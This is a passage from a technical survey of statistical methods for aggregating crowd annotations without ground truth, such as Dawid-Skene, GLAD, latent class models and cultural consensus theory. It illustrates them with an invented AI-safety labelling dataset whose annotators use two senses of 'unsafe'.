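Han and colleagues combine these models with Dawid-Skene. They give each annotator two abilities, one for positive items and one for negative items, so the model can represent someone who flags too much. If every item has the same difficulty and discrimination and nobody guesses, the result is the ordinary two-tag Dawid-Skene model. For both the X-rays and the sentence pairs, the version with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing predicted held-out tags best. No version fitted every aspect of the online workers' tags well, which Han and colleagues link to the workers'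 low quality and the small number of tags each gave.

### Tests on six crowd-labelled datasets

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether standard item response models work without an answer key. The method starts from the majority vote and, like GLAD, alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' abilities and the item properties. The paper also introduced a version with confusion matrices, in which the item response model sets the probability of a correct label and each annotator's confusion matrix divides the errors among the wrong labels.

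They compared these models with a majority vote, Dawid-Skene, GLAD, MACE and a vote that weights annotators by their agreement with the consensus. All six datasets had correct labels that experts had confirmed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed items and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Tags per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | MACE | GLAD | Two-parameter model | Two-parameter model with confusion |
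|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| Music genres | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| Everyday photographs | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

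Every method scored about 0.99 on the sixth dataset, which had about 51 tags per photograph. Some form of item response model came first on four of the six datasets, but by small margins. For the lookalike animals, confusion between particular species mattered more than item difficulty. Dawid-Skene does not model difficulty, but it easily beat GLAD, which does not model these confusions.

Modelling difficulty seems to improve a model's probabilities more than its labels. The Brier score measures the squared error of those probabilities, so lower is better. On five of the six datasets, GLAD had a better Brier score than MACE, which ignores difficulty, but nearly the same F1 score. On the text pairs, for example, GLAD's Brier score was 0.055 and MACE's was 0.069. One would expect this if an item's clarity mostly affects how sure the model is.

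Wullschleger and colleagues also fitted the models with the correct labels to see how much their absence had affected the estimates. Without the labels, the models recovered annotators' abilities well on every dataset except the everyday photographs. They recovered item difficulty less accurately and less consistently, and discrimination and guessing rates were even harder to recover. A team could therefore rely on such a model more for comparing annotators than for identifying individual difficult conversations. None of the six tasks concerned safety, where experts may disagree about which labels are correct.

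### Mistakes that annotators share

In GLAD, a difficult item makes annotators less reliable but does not draw them towards a particular wrong tag. Real annotators, however, often make the same mistake as each other. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, found that 61.0% of the annotators in an image dataset had mislabelled streets as "inside city", and 63.6% of those in a music dataset had mislabelled metal as rock. Such shared mistakes violate the assumption of conditional independence and can make the majority vote wrong.

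Their model has one confusion matrix that all annotators share and another for each individual. A weight w, which depends on both the annotator and the item, mixes the two:

P(tag) = w × P(tag in the common matrix) + (1 − w) × P(tag in the annotator's own matrix)

Suppose annotators label replies as "refusal" or "answer". The common matrix gives a 60% chance of mislabelling a refusal as an answer, and Ana's own matrix gives 5%. If the weight on the common matrix, w, is 0.7 for a polite, evasive refusal, Ana's chance of mislabelling it is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 44%. For a blunt refusal with w = 0.1, it is about 11%.

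One neural network learns w from the content of the items, and another learns to classify them. On new images, the resulting classifier was 87.1% accurate, compared with 85.3% for the next-best method and 83.1% for a classifier trained on GLAD's labels. On new music clips, it was 84.1% accurate, compared with 81.9% for the next-best method.

The modeller partly chooses how to split confusion between common and individual. If all annotators make the same mistake, the model can put it in the common matrix or repeat it in every individual one. Chu and colleagues therefore reward differences between the matrices during training. Without this adjustment, the model's lead over the best competing method fell to about 0.4 percentage points for images and 0.2 for music, which is within the variation between training runs. The evidence that annotators share mistakes is stronger than the evidence that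 the model can reliably identify which mistakes they share.

### Hard, borderline and underspecified items

Annotators may be unreliable on a conversation because it is hard, borderline or underspecified, and each calls for a different response.

A hard item has an answer that some annotators miss. For example, a reply about chemistry may look like a school experiment but include a step that produces a toxic gas. A chemist would spot it, and other annotators would probably agree once the chemist had explained it. Able annotators should agree on such items more than weak annotators do, which gives the items high discrimination. The remedy is to use better-qualified annotators or give them more time.

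A borderline item lies near the point on a graded scale where annotators switch from one tag to the other. Annotators may all understand a mildly insulting joke and still disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as "unsafe". A simple model gives each item a level of harm and each annotator a threshold, and sets the log-odds of the tag "unsafe" to the harm minus the threshold. If an item's harm level is 0, a strict annotator with a threshold of −1 tags it "unsafe" 73% of the time, and a lenient one with a threshold of 1 does so 27% of the time. If the harm level is 4, both do so at least 95% of the time. GLAD would assign low clarity to the item at 0, but more expertise would not settle its tag. The team has to decide where the line should be, or keep a graded score instead of using two tags.

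Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a fuller version of this model for hate speech. Their data included 50,070 social media comments, rated by 11,143 people on ten questions that ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The model estimates how hateful each comment is, how extreme each question is, each rater's threshold, and the steps between adjacent answers. Nine language models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.92), but their thresholds differed from people's. Across 33 language models, those with higher scores on an index of general capability tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52), which made them less likely to call a given comment hateful.

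Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree well even when a scale works badly. The language models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, scoring 0.76 on a measure similar to kappa. But the steps between the five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently require a more violent comment.

An underspecified item lacks the context needed to label it. For example, a dataset might include a reply that states the maximum dose of a painkiller but leave out an earlier message in which the user talked about suicide. Neither skill nor a clearer threshold would help an annotator who cannot see that message. The team could restore the missing text or offer a "cannot tell" tag. GLAD's limiting case, in which even the best annotator has a 50% chance of being right, seems to describe such items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*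 (2026) mentions a related approach from 2021, in which Rodriguez and colleagues gave each test question an upper limit on the chance of a correct answer and used it to filter out unsolvable questions. But an underspecified item may look clear if most annotators make the same assumption about the missing context, such as when nine in ten assume that the painkiller question is innocent.

Graded ratings can help to identify borderline items. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" that measures how far annotators split between the two ends of a scale:

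index = 2 × min(share low, share high) × (1 − share in the middle)

On a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 give an index of 0.16, while ratings of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 give 0.64. The first pattern suggests a borderline item. The second suggests that annotators interpret or judge the item differently, though it can also arise when they guess differently about missing context. In one of Zhang and Çöltekin's examples, a comment criticised men who use degrading words for their girlfriends. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, perhaps because it repeated those words. If annotators can choose only "safe" or "unsafe", a borderline comment can produce the same three-to-two split.

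### One right tag per item

GLAD, the item response models for crowd labels and the model of common confusions all assume that each item has one right tag. Low clarity means that an item's tags are unreliable evidence of the right one, but it does not show why. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used the Rasch model without assuming that any hate speech label was correct. The mathematics was the same, but without that assumption the estimates did not describe skill or error. The paper instead interpreted "ability" as a person's tendency to detect hate speech and suggested that "difficulty" could be read as how controversial an item was.

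The invented dataset has the same problem. When a harmful request gets a safe reply, the correct tag depends on which of the two senses an annotator uses, and 68% of the tags on these conversations are "safe". If GLAD gave every annotator an ability of 1 and treated "safe" as the correct tag, it would estimate a clarity of about 0.75 for these conversations, compared with 2.9 for the rest. It would therefore rate them as more difficult, although each annotator finds them as easy to tag as the others.

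If the abilities can vary, GLAD may instead give low ability estimates to the three annotators in ten who use the conversation sense. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that annotators with valid minority views may receive biased ability estimates. One way to investigate is to ask annotators for their reasons, as the VariErr study did for ambiguous sentence pairs. The tags can also help distinguish mistakes from a different reading of the label, because different annotators tend to mislabel different blurred items, while the same three in ten object to nearly every refused request.

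## Finding two senses behind one label

A Dawid-Skene model with one class per tag can only treat a difference in meaning as error, but a model with more latent classes than tags can represent the difference directly.

### A difference in meaning counted as error

Suppose ten annotators label every conversation in the invented dataset, seven using the reply sense and three using the conversation sense. The two senses give different tags to a conversation with a harmful request and a safe reply, so we call such a conversation "disputed". The dataset has three kinds of conversation, so a two-class Dawid-Skene model has to merge the disputed conversations with another kind.

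Either merger breaks conditional independence. If the disputed conversations join the harmless ones, the three conversation-sense annotators tend to label the same members of that class "unsafe". If they join the conversations with harmful replies, the seven reply-sense annotators tend to label the same members of that class "safe". Correlated labels from seven annotators reduce the likelihood more than correlated labels from three, so the best fit puts the disputed conversations with the harmless ones, and the "unsafe" class then corresponds to harmful replies.

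This makes the conversation-sense annotators look inaccurate. Their sensitivity, the share of the unsafe class that they tag "unsafe", is 95%, but their specificity, the share of the safe class that they tag "safe", is only 61%, as in the earlier confusion matrix. Their specificity is low because they tag nearly all the disputed conversations "unsafe".

Now reverse the proportions, with three annotators using the reply sense and seven the conversation sense. The unsafe class now follows conversation harm, so it contains the disputed conversations as well as those with harmful replies. A reply-sense annotator tags 5% of the former and 95% of the latter "unsafe":

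sensitivity = (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) / 0.50 = 0.41

| Panel | What the "unsafe" class follows | Reply-sense annotators | Conversation-sense annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 reply sense, 3 conversation sense | Harmful reply | sensitivity 95%, specificity 95% | sensitivity 95%, specificity 61% |
| 3 reply sense, 7 conversation sense | Anything harmful | sensitivity 41%, specificity 95% | sensitivity 95%, specificity 95% |

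A reply-sense annotator's estimated sensitivity therefore falls from 95% to 41% when the colleagues change, even if the annotator gives every conversation the same tag as before. A team that trusted the estimates might conclude that this person misses most of the unsafe conversations and needs retraining.

These figures approximate the fit, because the model infers the classes from the tags, not from the replies. If three or four of the seven reply-sense annotators mistag the same disputed conversation, the model may partly assign it to the unsafe class. That happens on fewer than 4 in 1,000 disputed conversations, so with plenty of data the estimates should be within a percentage point of those in the table.

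The classes do not always follow the larger group's sense of the label, because the share of the dataset left with correlated tags also matters. With five annotators of each kind, the classes would follow conversation harm, because merging the disputed conversations with those that have harmful replies would leave correlated tags in only 50% of the dataset, compared with 80% if they were merged with the harmless conversations.

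### Three classes for two tags

The remedy is to allow more latent classes than tags. Agresti and Lang (1993), in *Quasi-Symmetric Latent Class Models, with Application to Rater Agreement*, point out that the classes need not match the rating categories in number. With three classes and two tags, each annotator has a confusion matrix with three rows and two columns. These are the matrices for the invented dataset:

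| Latent class | Share | Reply sense: "unsafe" | Reply sense: "safe" | Conversation sense: "unsafe" | Conversation sense: "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Disputed | 30% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Harmful reply | 20% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Every annotator now has an error rate of 5%. The disputed class consists of the conversations on which the two kinds of annotator reliably differ. Each annotator's confusion matrix has two identical rows, so no single annotator distinguishes all three classes, but the panel as a whole does.

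The model can distinguish between conversations that a majority vote would treat identically. Suppose three of the ten annotators tag a conversation "unsafe". If they are the three conversation-sense annotators, the conversation is disputed with probability above 0.999. If they are three of the reply-sense annotators, it is harmless with probability above 0.999, and the three tags were probably slips.

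*The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) also has more hidden labels than an annotator can choose from. It combines datasets whose annotators used different schemas, each of which might merge several labels from a full list into one coarser label. In these terms, the reply sense and the conversation sense are two schemas over the same three classes. When a project merges labels on purpose, its schemas are known, but here nobody has recorded which sense each annotator uses.

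Ordinary crowd-labelling software usually can't find two senses behind one label. Wullschleger and colleagues took most of their comparison methods from the crowd-kit library, and all of those methods estimate one true label per item from the available tags. General software for latent class analysis, such as the R package poLCA (Linzer and Lewis, 2011), lets the user set the number of classes. poLCA treats each conversation as a survey respondent and each annotator's tag as the answer to a question.

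### Why vote counts are not enough

Vote counts alone cannot distinguish two senses of a label from guesswork, at least when each conversation gets its own random draw of annotators. Teams often use these counts to find ambiguous items, assuming that a split vote marks a conversation with two readings.

Imagine a large pool of annotators, 70% of them using the reply sense. A platform draws some at random for each disputed conversation. The chance that any one of them says "unsafe" is

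0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.32

Because the platform draws annotators independently, their tags are independent too, as long as we do not know who the annotators are. Two of them agree if both say "unsafe" or both say "safe":

0.32² + 0.68² = 0.565

Now replace the pool with annotators who have no view about disputed conversations and simply say "unsafe" with probability 0.32. The share of "unsafe" tags is again 32%, and two annotators again agree 56.5% of the time. Nor does it help to collect more tags. With n tags per conversation, the probability of exactly k "unsafe" tags is the same in both pools:

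P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × 0.32^k × 0.68^(n − k)

With five tags, for example, 14.5% of disputed conversations get no "unsafe" tag, whichever pool they come from. Any statistic that depends only on the counts must therefore be the same across pools, including the majority vote, the percentage of "unsafe" votes and measures of how evenly the votes split.

The annotators' identities distinguish the two pools. Two annotators who share a sense agree about a disputed conversation if both apply it correctly or both make a mistake, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Two annotators with different senses agree only if exactly one makes a mistake, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

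| On disputed conversations | Two senses | Everyone guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Tags that are "unsafe" | 32% | 32% |
| Agreement between a random pair | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Agreement between a same-sense pair | 90.5% | – |
| Agreement between a cross-sense pair | 9.5% | – |

A random pair shares a sense 58% of the time. Pairs agree at a rate of 0.905 when they share a sense and 0.095 when they don't, so the overall agreement rate is 0.58 × 0.905 + 0.42 × 0.095 = 0.565, exactly the rate for guessing.

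A team can tell polysemy from guessing without knowing in advance which conversations are disputed. Over the whole dataset, same-sense pairs of annotators agree on 90.5% of conversations and cross-sense pairs on 66.2%. If everyone had guessed on the disputed conversations, every pair would agree on about 80.3%. A table of pairwise agreement would therefore show two blocks under polysemy and roughly equal values under guessing.

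This comparison needs pairs of annotators who have labelled enough of the same items. With 100 conversations in common, the standard error of a cross-sense pair's agreement is nearly 5 percentage points, which is small enough for a gap of 24 points to be noticeable. If the AEGIS2.0 team had spread its work evenly, each pair of its twelve annotators would have had about 1,300 items in common. Nobody could make the comparison from a release that gave only vote counts for each tag.

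The argument depends on how annotators are matched with items. Agresti (1992), in *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, distinguishes "varying panel" designs, in which each item gets a separate random panel, from "fixed panel" designs, in which the same observers rate every item. With the fixed panel of seven and three, the vote counts do contain a clue, because they are more regular than guessing would produce. Exactly three of the ten annotators say "unsafe" on about 63% of the disputed conversations, compared with 26% for ten guessers. Average agreement within this panel is also a little lower, at 52.7%, because the two annotators use different senses in 21 of its 45 pairs. This regularity suggests that the annotators differ from one another in some consistent way, but the counts do not show which annotators share a sense.

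### How many annotators three classes need

Even when every annotator's identity is recorded, identifying three classes requires enough annotators. Having more free numbers in the data than unknowns in the model does not guarantee that there are enough. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, recall a model with three classes and four two-way variables, which correspond to four annotators who each choose between two tags. The model has 14 unknowns, and the frequencies of the 16 tag patterns give 15 free numbers. But the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data equally well.

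A theorem by Joseph Kruskal from the 1970s gives a safer test. It concerns three annotators, and it depends on how different the rows of their confusion matrices are. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number m such that every set of m rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose that the three matrices have Kruskal ranks K₁, K₂ and K₃, that there are r classes, and that every class has some items. If tags are conditionally independent, the model is identifiable whenever

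K₁ + K₂ + K₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For two classes, the right-hand side is 6. An annotator whose two rows differ has a Kruskal rank of 2, so the ranks of three such annotators sum to exactly 6. This agrees with the earlier result for Carla, Dan and Eve.

For three classes, the right-hand side is 8. A matrix with only two columns cannot have a rank above 2, so three annotators reach 6 at most. Allman and colleagues get around this by combining annotators into three blocks and treating each block as a single annotator with more tags. A pair, for instance, has four possible joint tags. Here is the matrix for one reply-sense and one conversation-sense annotator:

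| Latent class | Both say "unsafe" | Only the reply-sense annotator does | Only the conversation-sense annotator does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.25% |
| Disputed | 4.75% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 4.75% |
| Harmful reply | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% |

Each row has about 90% of its weight in a column where the other two have very little, so no row is a weighted sum of the others and the Kruskal rank is 3. Three mixed pairs give 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is more than 8, so three reply-sense and three conversation-sense annotators are enough to identify the three classes. Only the proof needs the pairs, and a team can fit the model without knowing who uses which sense.

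Allman and colleagues also give a general bound. With two tags, r classes are identifiable for nearly all parameter values if the number of annotators is at least

2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For three classes this is five, one fewer than in the example. "Nearly all" has an exact meaning: the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would avoid them with probability 1.

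The invented dataset is one of the exceptions, because each of its annotators has two identical rows. Only conversation-sense annotators treat harmless and disputed conversations differently, so only their labels help separate those two classes. With just two such annotators, the problem reduces to two annotators and two classes, which has too many unknowns, as before. Separating disputed conversations from harmful replies likewise takes three reply-sense annotators. So in this example three of each kind are necessary as well as sufficient, and the panel of seven and three only just has enough.

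Real annotators would almost never have two exactly equal rows, so the bound of five would usually apply. But if two rows are nearly equal, estimation may take a very large amount of data. A team that suspects a minority sense should probably aim for well over three annotators who might hold it.

Grouping annotators is also useful for computation. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) describes an algorithm that divides workers into three groups and uses the groups' combined labels to estimate each worker's confusion matrix. The matrices are square, with one class for each tag, so the algorithm would need changes to detect a disputed class.

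### Choosing the number of classes

Kruskal's theorem takes the number of classes as given, and Allman and colleagues leave the choice of that number aside. In practice, analysts fit the model with one class, two, three and so on, and compare the results. The best likelihood can never fall when a class is added, because the larger model can always copy the smaller one. Analysts therefore use criteria that subtract something for complexity. Two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and lower values are better for both:

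AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of items and L is the maximum likelihood. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more items.

In the invented dataset with ten annotators, going from two classes to three raises p from 21 to 32. With 1,000 conversations, this adds 76 to the BIC penalty, while −2 ln L falls by about 1,240. BIC therefore strongly favours three classes, though real annotators would rarely be so consistent.

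Agresti and Lang's data come closer to what a team might meet. Seven pathologists examined 118 slides of tissue from the cervix and judged whether each showed carcinoma. A model with two classes fitted poorly. Linzer and Lewis use the same slides to demonstrate their software, and both criteria favour three classes:

| Number of classes | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 664.5 | 706.1 |
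| 3 | 23 | 633.4 | 697.1 |
| 4 | 31 | 641.6 | 727.5 |

The next table gives the estimated chance that each pathologist diagnoses carcinoma in each of the three classes:

| Pathologist | Class 1 (37% of slides) | Class 2 (18%) | Class 3 (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 51% | 100% |
| B | 14% | 100% | 98% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| D | 0% | 6% | 59% |
| E | 6% | 75% | 100% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 48% |
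| G | 0% | 63% | 100% |

Class 2 looks much like the disputed class in the invented dataset. B always diagnoses carcinoma there, while C and F never do. This pattern could mean that "carcinoma" had two senses in this group, but it isn't enough to conclude that.

F diagnosed carcinoma on 25 slides, and B diagnosed it on all of those and 54 others. The pathologists had originally used a five-point severity scale, and later analysts merged its top three points into "carcinoma". So a simpler explanation may be that B needed less evidence than F to choose the third point. Agresti thinks a threshold model, like the one for borderline items, often suits graded scales like this better than a fixed number of classes.

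The same doubt applies to the invented dataset. Every conversation that is unsafe in the reply sense is also unsafe in the conversation sense, so the conversation-sense annotators could be mistaken for stricter annotators who use the reply sense. The two explanations would be easier to separate if each sense covered something that the other left out. For example, annotators who judge only the user would label a harmful reply to an innocent request as safe, even though it is unsafe in the reply sense.

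An added class may also reflect difficulty. In the earlier example, everyone labels the blurred conversations correctly only 55% of the time. A three-class model would tend to put these conversations in their own class, where every annotator says "unsafe" about half the time. The confusion matrices do help to distinguish this case from two senses, because with two senses some annotators would say "unsafe" for most of the class and others would rarely say it.

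A class's rows don't show whether its members share a topic. Suppose everyone judges only the reply, but three annotators in ten regard any talk of drugs as unsafe. If 30% of the conversations contain harmless advice about drugs, they will form a class with exactly the same rows as the disputed class. The only way to find out what the members of a class have in common is to read some of them.

Extra classes can also compensate when annotators' labels are not conditionally independent, for example because two annotators consult each other. Bowers and Culpepper (2023), in *Domain Latent Class Models*, explain that the dependence within classes shrinks as the classes become smaller and more uniform. It disappears by the time there is a class for every possible pattern of answers, which for ten annotators and two tags would mean 1,024 classes. In one of their examples, dependence between two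 survey questions doubles the number of classes needed. They warn that adding classes to account for dependence tends to overfit and gives results that are hard to interpret.

Naming the classes can also mislead. In the pathologists' data, F diagnosed carcinoma on fewer than half of the slides in class 3, the class most naturally called "carcinoma". Agresti cautions against "the temptation to interpret latent classes too literally" and against assuming that a rating that matches the class must be correct. For safety labels, a good fit with three classes is a reason to look for a second sense, but it does not establish that there is one.

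### Shades of meaning in photographs

Kovashka and Grauman recovered several meanings of a single word from real crowd labels. They chose twelve words that seemed likely to have different shades of meaning. Seven described shoes, including "open", "ornate", "formal" and "brown", and five described scenes, including "cluttered" and "rustic". For each word, they used 250 to 1,000 photographs and an average of 195 workers. Each worker said whether the word applied to each of 50 randomly chosen photographs, without seeing any example pictures. Kovashka and Grauman excluded workers who answered three repeated questions inconsistently, to capture differences in meaning rather than careless mistakes.

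On average, a worker labelled about 20% of the photographs for a word, so two workers typically had only about ten in common. That is too few to compare workers pair by pair. Kovashka and Grauman instead used matrix factorisation, a technique from film recommendation, which describes every worker and every photograph by a short list of numbers:

label of worker i on photograph j ≈ Σ_d a_id × x_jd

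x_jd measures how strongly feature d is present in the photograph, and a_id measures how much that feature matters to the worker. For "open", one feature might be an open toe and another an open heel. Nobody names the features in advance, because the algorithm finds numbers that reproduce the known labels. Two workers who have never seen the same photograph can get similar a_id values if both resemble a third worker.

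They used 50 features and grouped workers with similar lists by K-means clustering. Each group stands for one shade of the word's meaning. In the invented dataset, the features might be a harmful request and a harmful reply. Conversation-sense annotators would then put their weight on the request, because every harmful conversation in the dataset has a harmful request, and reply-sense annotators would put theirs on the reply. This method groups annotators, as do models that give each group its own truth, whereas latent class analysis groups items.

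To choose the number of groups, Kovashka and Grauman used the silhouette coefficient. For each worker, let a be the average distance to others in the same group and b the average distance to the other groups. The worker's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the coefficient is the average score. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. It selected between 5 and 10 shades per word.

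The shades were mostly easy to interpret. One for "brown" covered chocolate-coloured shoes, and another covered lighter, golden ones. For "ornate", one group looked for straps and buckles and another for patterns. Some workers applied "open area" to outdoor scenes and others to large rooms.

Kovashka and Grauman then tested whether the shades helped to predict how a particular worker would label new photographs. For each shade, they took a majority vote among only that group's workers and used the result to adapt a general classifier. They compared this with a single classifier trained on everyone's majority vote, and with classifiers adapted to one worker at a time. Each worker contributed about ten labels for training. These are the percentages of labels predicted correctly for some of the words, with the average over all twelve:

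| Word | One classifier for everyone | One per worker | One per shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 66.5 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Ornate | 56.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| Modern | 51.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Brown | 69.5 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| Rustic | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 64.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 |

The classifiers for shades of meaning did best on every word. They beat a single classifier by 8 points for "open" but by less than 1 for "rustic", so shades evidently matter more for some words than for others. Adapting to individual workers helped less, and for "brown" it made the predictions worse. Each worker provides only ten labels to learn from, while the worker's group provides many more.

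Better predictions do not prove that the groups differ in meaning, because workers in one group might say "yes" more readily than those in another. Kovashka and Grauman tested meaning more directly, using written explanations that workers gave for some of their labels and that the algorithm never saw. If a group shares a meaning, its explanations should concentrate on a few topics. Kovashka and Grauman measured this with topic entropy, which is lower when the text is more focused. For the numbers of shades that the silhouette coefficient favoured, entropy was about 0.2 lower than for groups based on the visual similarity of the photographs.

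With only two groups, however, the groups based on visual similarity had the more focused explanations. This matters for a tag like "unsafe", where a team may be looking for just two senses. The method also cannot find that a word has a single meaning. Kovashka and Grauman describe it as able to return just one shade, but their experiments considered only 2 to 15 shades, and the silhouette coefficient needs at least two groups to compare.

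## Groups of annotators who apply different standards

A model can divide the annotators into truth groups instead of adding classes of items. The annotators in a truth group share one standard for the right tag. A truth-group model gives every item one right tag per group and measures each annotator's mistakes against their own group's tags. In the invented dataset, the seven reply-sense annotators would form one group and the three conversation-sense annotators another, and each of the ten would have an error rate of 5%.

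### Splitting items or splitting annotators

With two groups and two tags, an item can have four combinations of right tags:

| Right tag in the reply sense | Right tag in the conversation sense | Share of the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 50% (harmless) |
| safe | unsafe | 30% (disputed) |
| unsafe | unsafe | 20% (harmful reply) |
| unsafe | safe | none |

Each combination is a latent class. The last class is empty in this dataset, but it could contain items if the second group judged only the user's request.

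A truth-group model is therefore a latent class model with a restriction on the confusion matrices. A reply-sense annotator's labels depend only on the right tag in the reply sense, so the annotator's matrix must have identical rows for the two classes where that tag is "safe", and identical rows for the two where it is "unsafe". The matrices of the three-class model already had this pattern, and splitting the items describes the same structure as splitting the annotators.

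With ten annotators, the restriction reduces the number of parameters from 43 for four unrestricted classes to 23 for two truth groups, although the model may also have to estimate each annotator's group. The number of possible classes doubles with each further group, so five groups could need 32 classes. The restriction also rules out a class of blurred conversations on which everyone guesses. If the data contain any, a truth-group model has to attribute the disagreement on them to slips or to a difference between the groups.

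Some models group annotators but assume that each item has the same true label for all groups. *Learning Ambiguity from Crowd Sequential Annotations* (Lu, 2023), for example, clusters annotators with similar confusion matrices, then looks for ambiguous items in the disagreements within the most reliable cluster. In the invented dataset, this method would probably put annotators who use different senses of the label into different clusters, and then ignore the disagreement between those clusters.

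### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists also have to work without an answer key when they ask people about their own culture. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory for this purpose. Informant i knows the culture's answer to a question with probability D_i, the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses. If a question has L possible answers, two informants should give the same one with probability

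P(match) = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L

An annotator who answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly has a competence of 0.9, because they know the answer to 90% of the questions and guess the rest, getting half of those right. Two such annotators should agree on 0.81 + 0.19 / 2 = 90.5% of items, as same-sense pairs do in the invented dataset. We can calculate the product D_i × D_j for each pair from their observed agreement, and with at least three annotators these products determine each person's competence, much as they did for Carla, Dan and Eve.

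Romney and colleagues tested this method on 41 students' answers to 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences estimated without the answer key had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from it. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong.

The theory assumes that all informants share one answer key, and it includes a test of that assumption. The test uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain which informants agree. If there is one key, every informant should have a positive weight on the first factor, and that factor should be several times as large as the second.

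Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews about 27 diseases with people in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot remedies and which needed cold ones, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative weights on the first. The researchers concluded that these informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

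Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, reanalysed the interviews with a model that allows several answer keys. The EM algorithm alternates between assigning respondents to groups and estimating each group's answers, and BIC selects the number of groups. The analysis found one group for contagion and two for remedies. The two remedy groups agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. On those 14, one group thought contagious diseases needed hot remedies and other diseases cold ones (a correlation of 0.79), and the other group thought the opposite (−0.85).

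The vote counts alone would not have revealed the groups. For each of the 14 diseases, between 10 and 15 of the 23 people chose "hot", as they might have by guessing. The correlations are good evidence that the groups are real, because the answers about contagion came from a separate question that was not used to form the groups. But the sample is small, and Romney and colleagues had looked for a single shared answer key among the 12 people with positive weights and did not find one.

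The same method did well on US Senate votes, where the division by party is known. From 19 votes on trade union issues, and without using party labels, it found two groups of Democrats and two of Republicans, with only one Republican and one independent out of place. However, each extra group adds one parameter per question, so the method suits data with many respondents and few questions. A safety dataset usually has few annotators and thousands of conversations.

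Labels with two senses can also pass a test for a single consensus. In the invented dataset, agreement corrected for guessing is 0.81 between annotators who use the same sense and 0.32 between annotators who use different senses. All the values are positive because the two senses agree on 70% of conversations. In the panel where seven annotators use one sense and three use the other, every annotator has a positive weight on the first factor, which is a little over three times as large as the second. Mueller and Veinott give a ratio above 3 as the usual rule of thumb for a single consensus, so a team that followed it would miss the second sense.

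A better approach is to count how many factors stand out. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, assume that there are one or more truths and that each informant follows exactly one of them. They show that the correlation between two informants' answers is then a product of three other correlations:

correlation(i, j) = correlation(i, i's truth) × correlation(j, j's truth) × correlation(i's truth, j's truth)

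When informants share the same truth, the last term is 1, and the pattern has a single factor. Each additional truth should add another sizeable factor, with a sharp drop in size after the last one. In the invented dataset, the drop comes after the second factor, which is about ten times as large as the third.

Their model is for answers on a continuous scale, such as a harm score from 0 to 1. The version for yes-or-no answers dates from 2012, and Anders and Batchelder (2015) added one for ordered ratings in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*. Crowd labels are also sparse, because most annotators see only a fraction of the items. Gürkan and Suchow (2023) consider the classic theory ineffective on such data and propose a more flexible extension in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*.

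### Schools of thought

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, group people afresh for every task. They assume that reliable workers tend to agree with many others and that clear tasks produce a few large groups of answers. The size of a worker's group on a task is then roughly a product:

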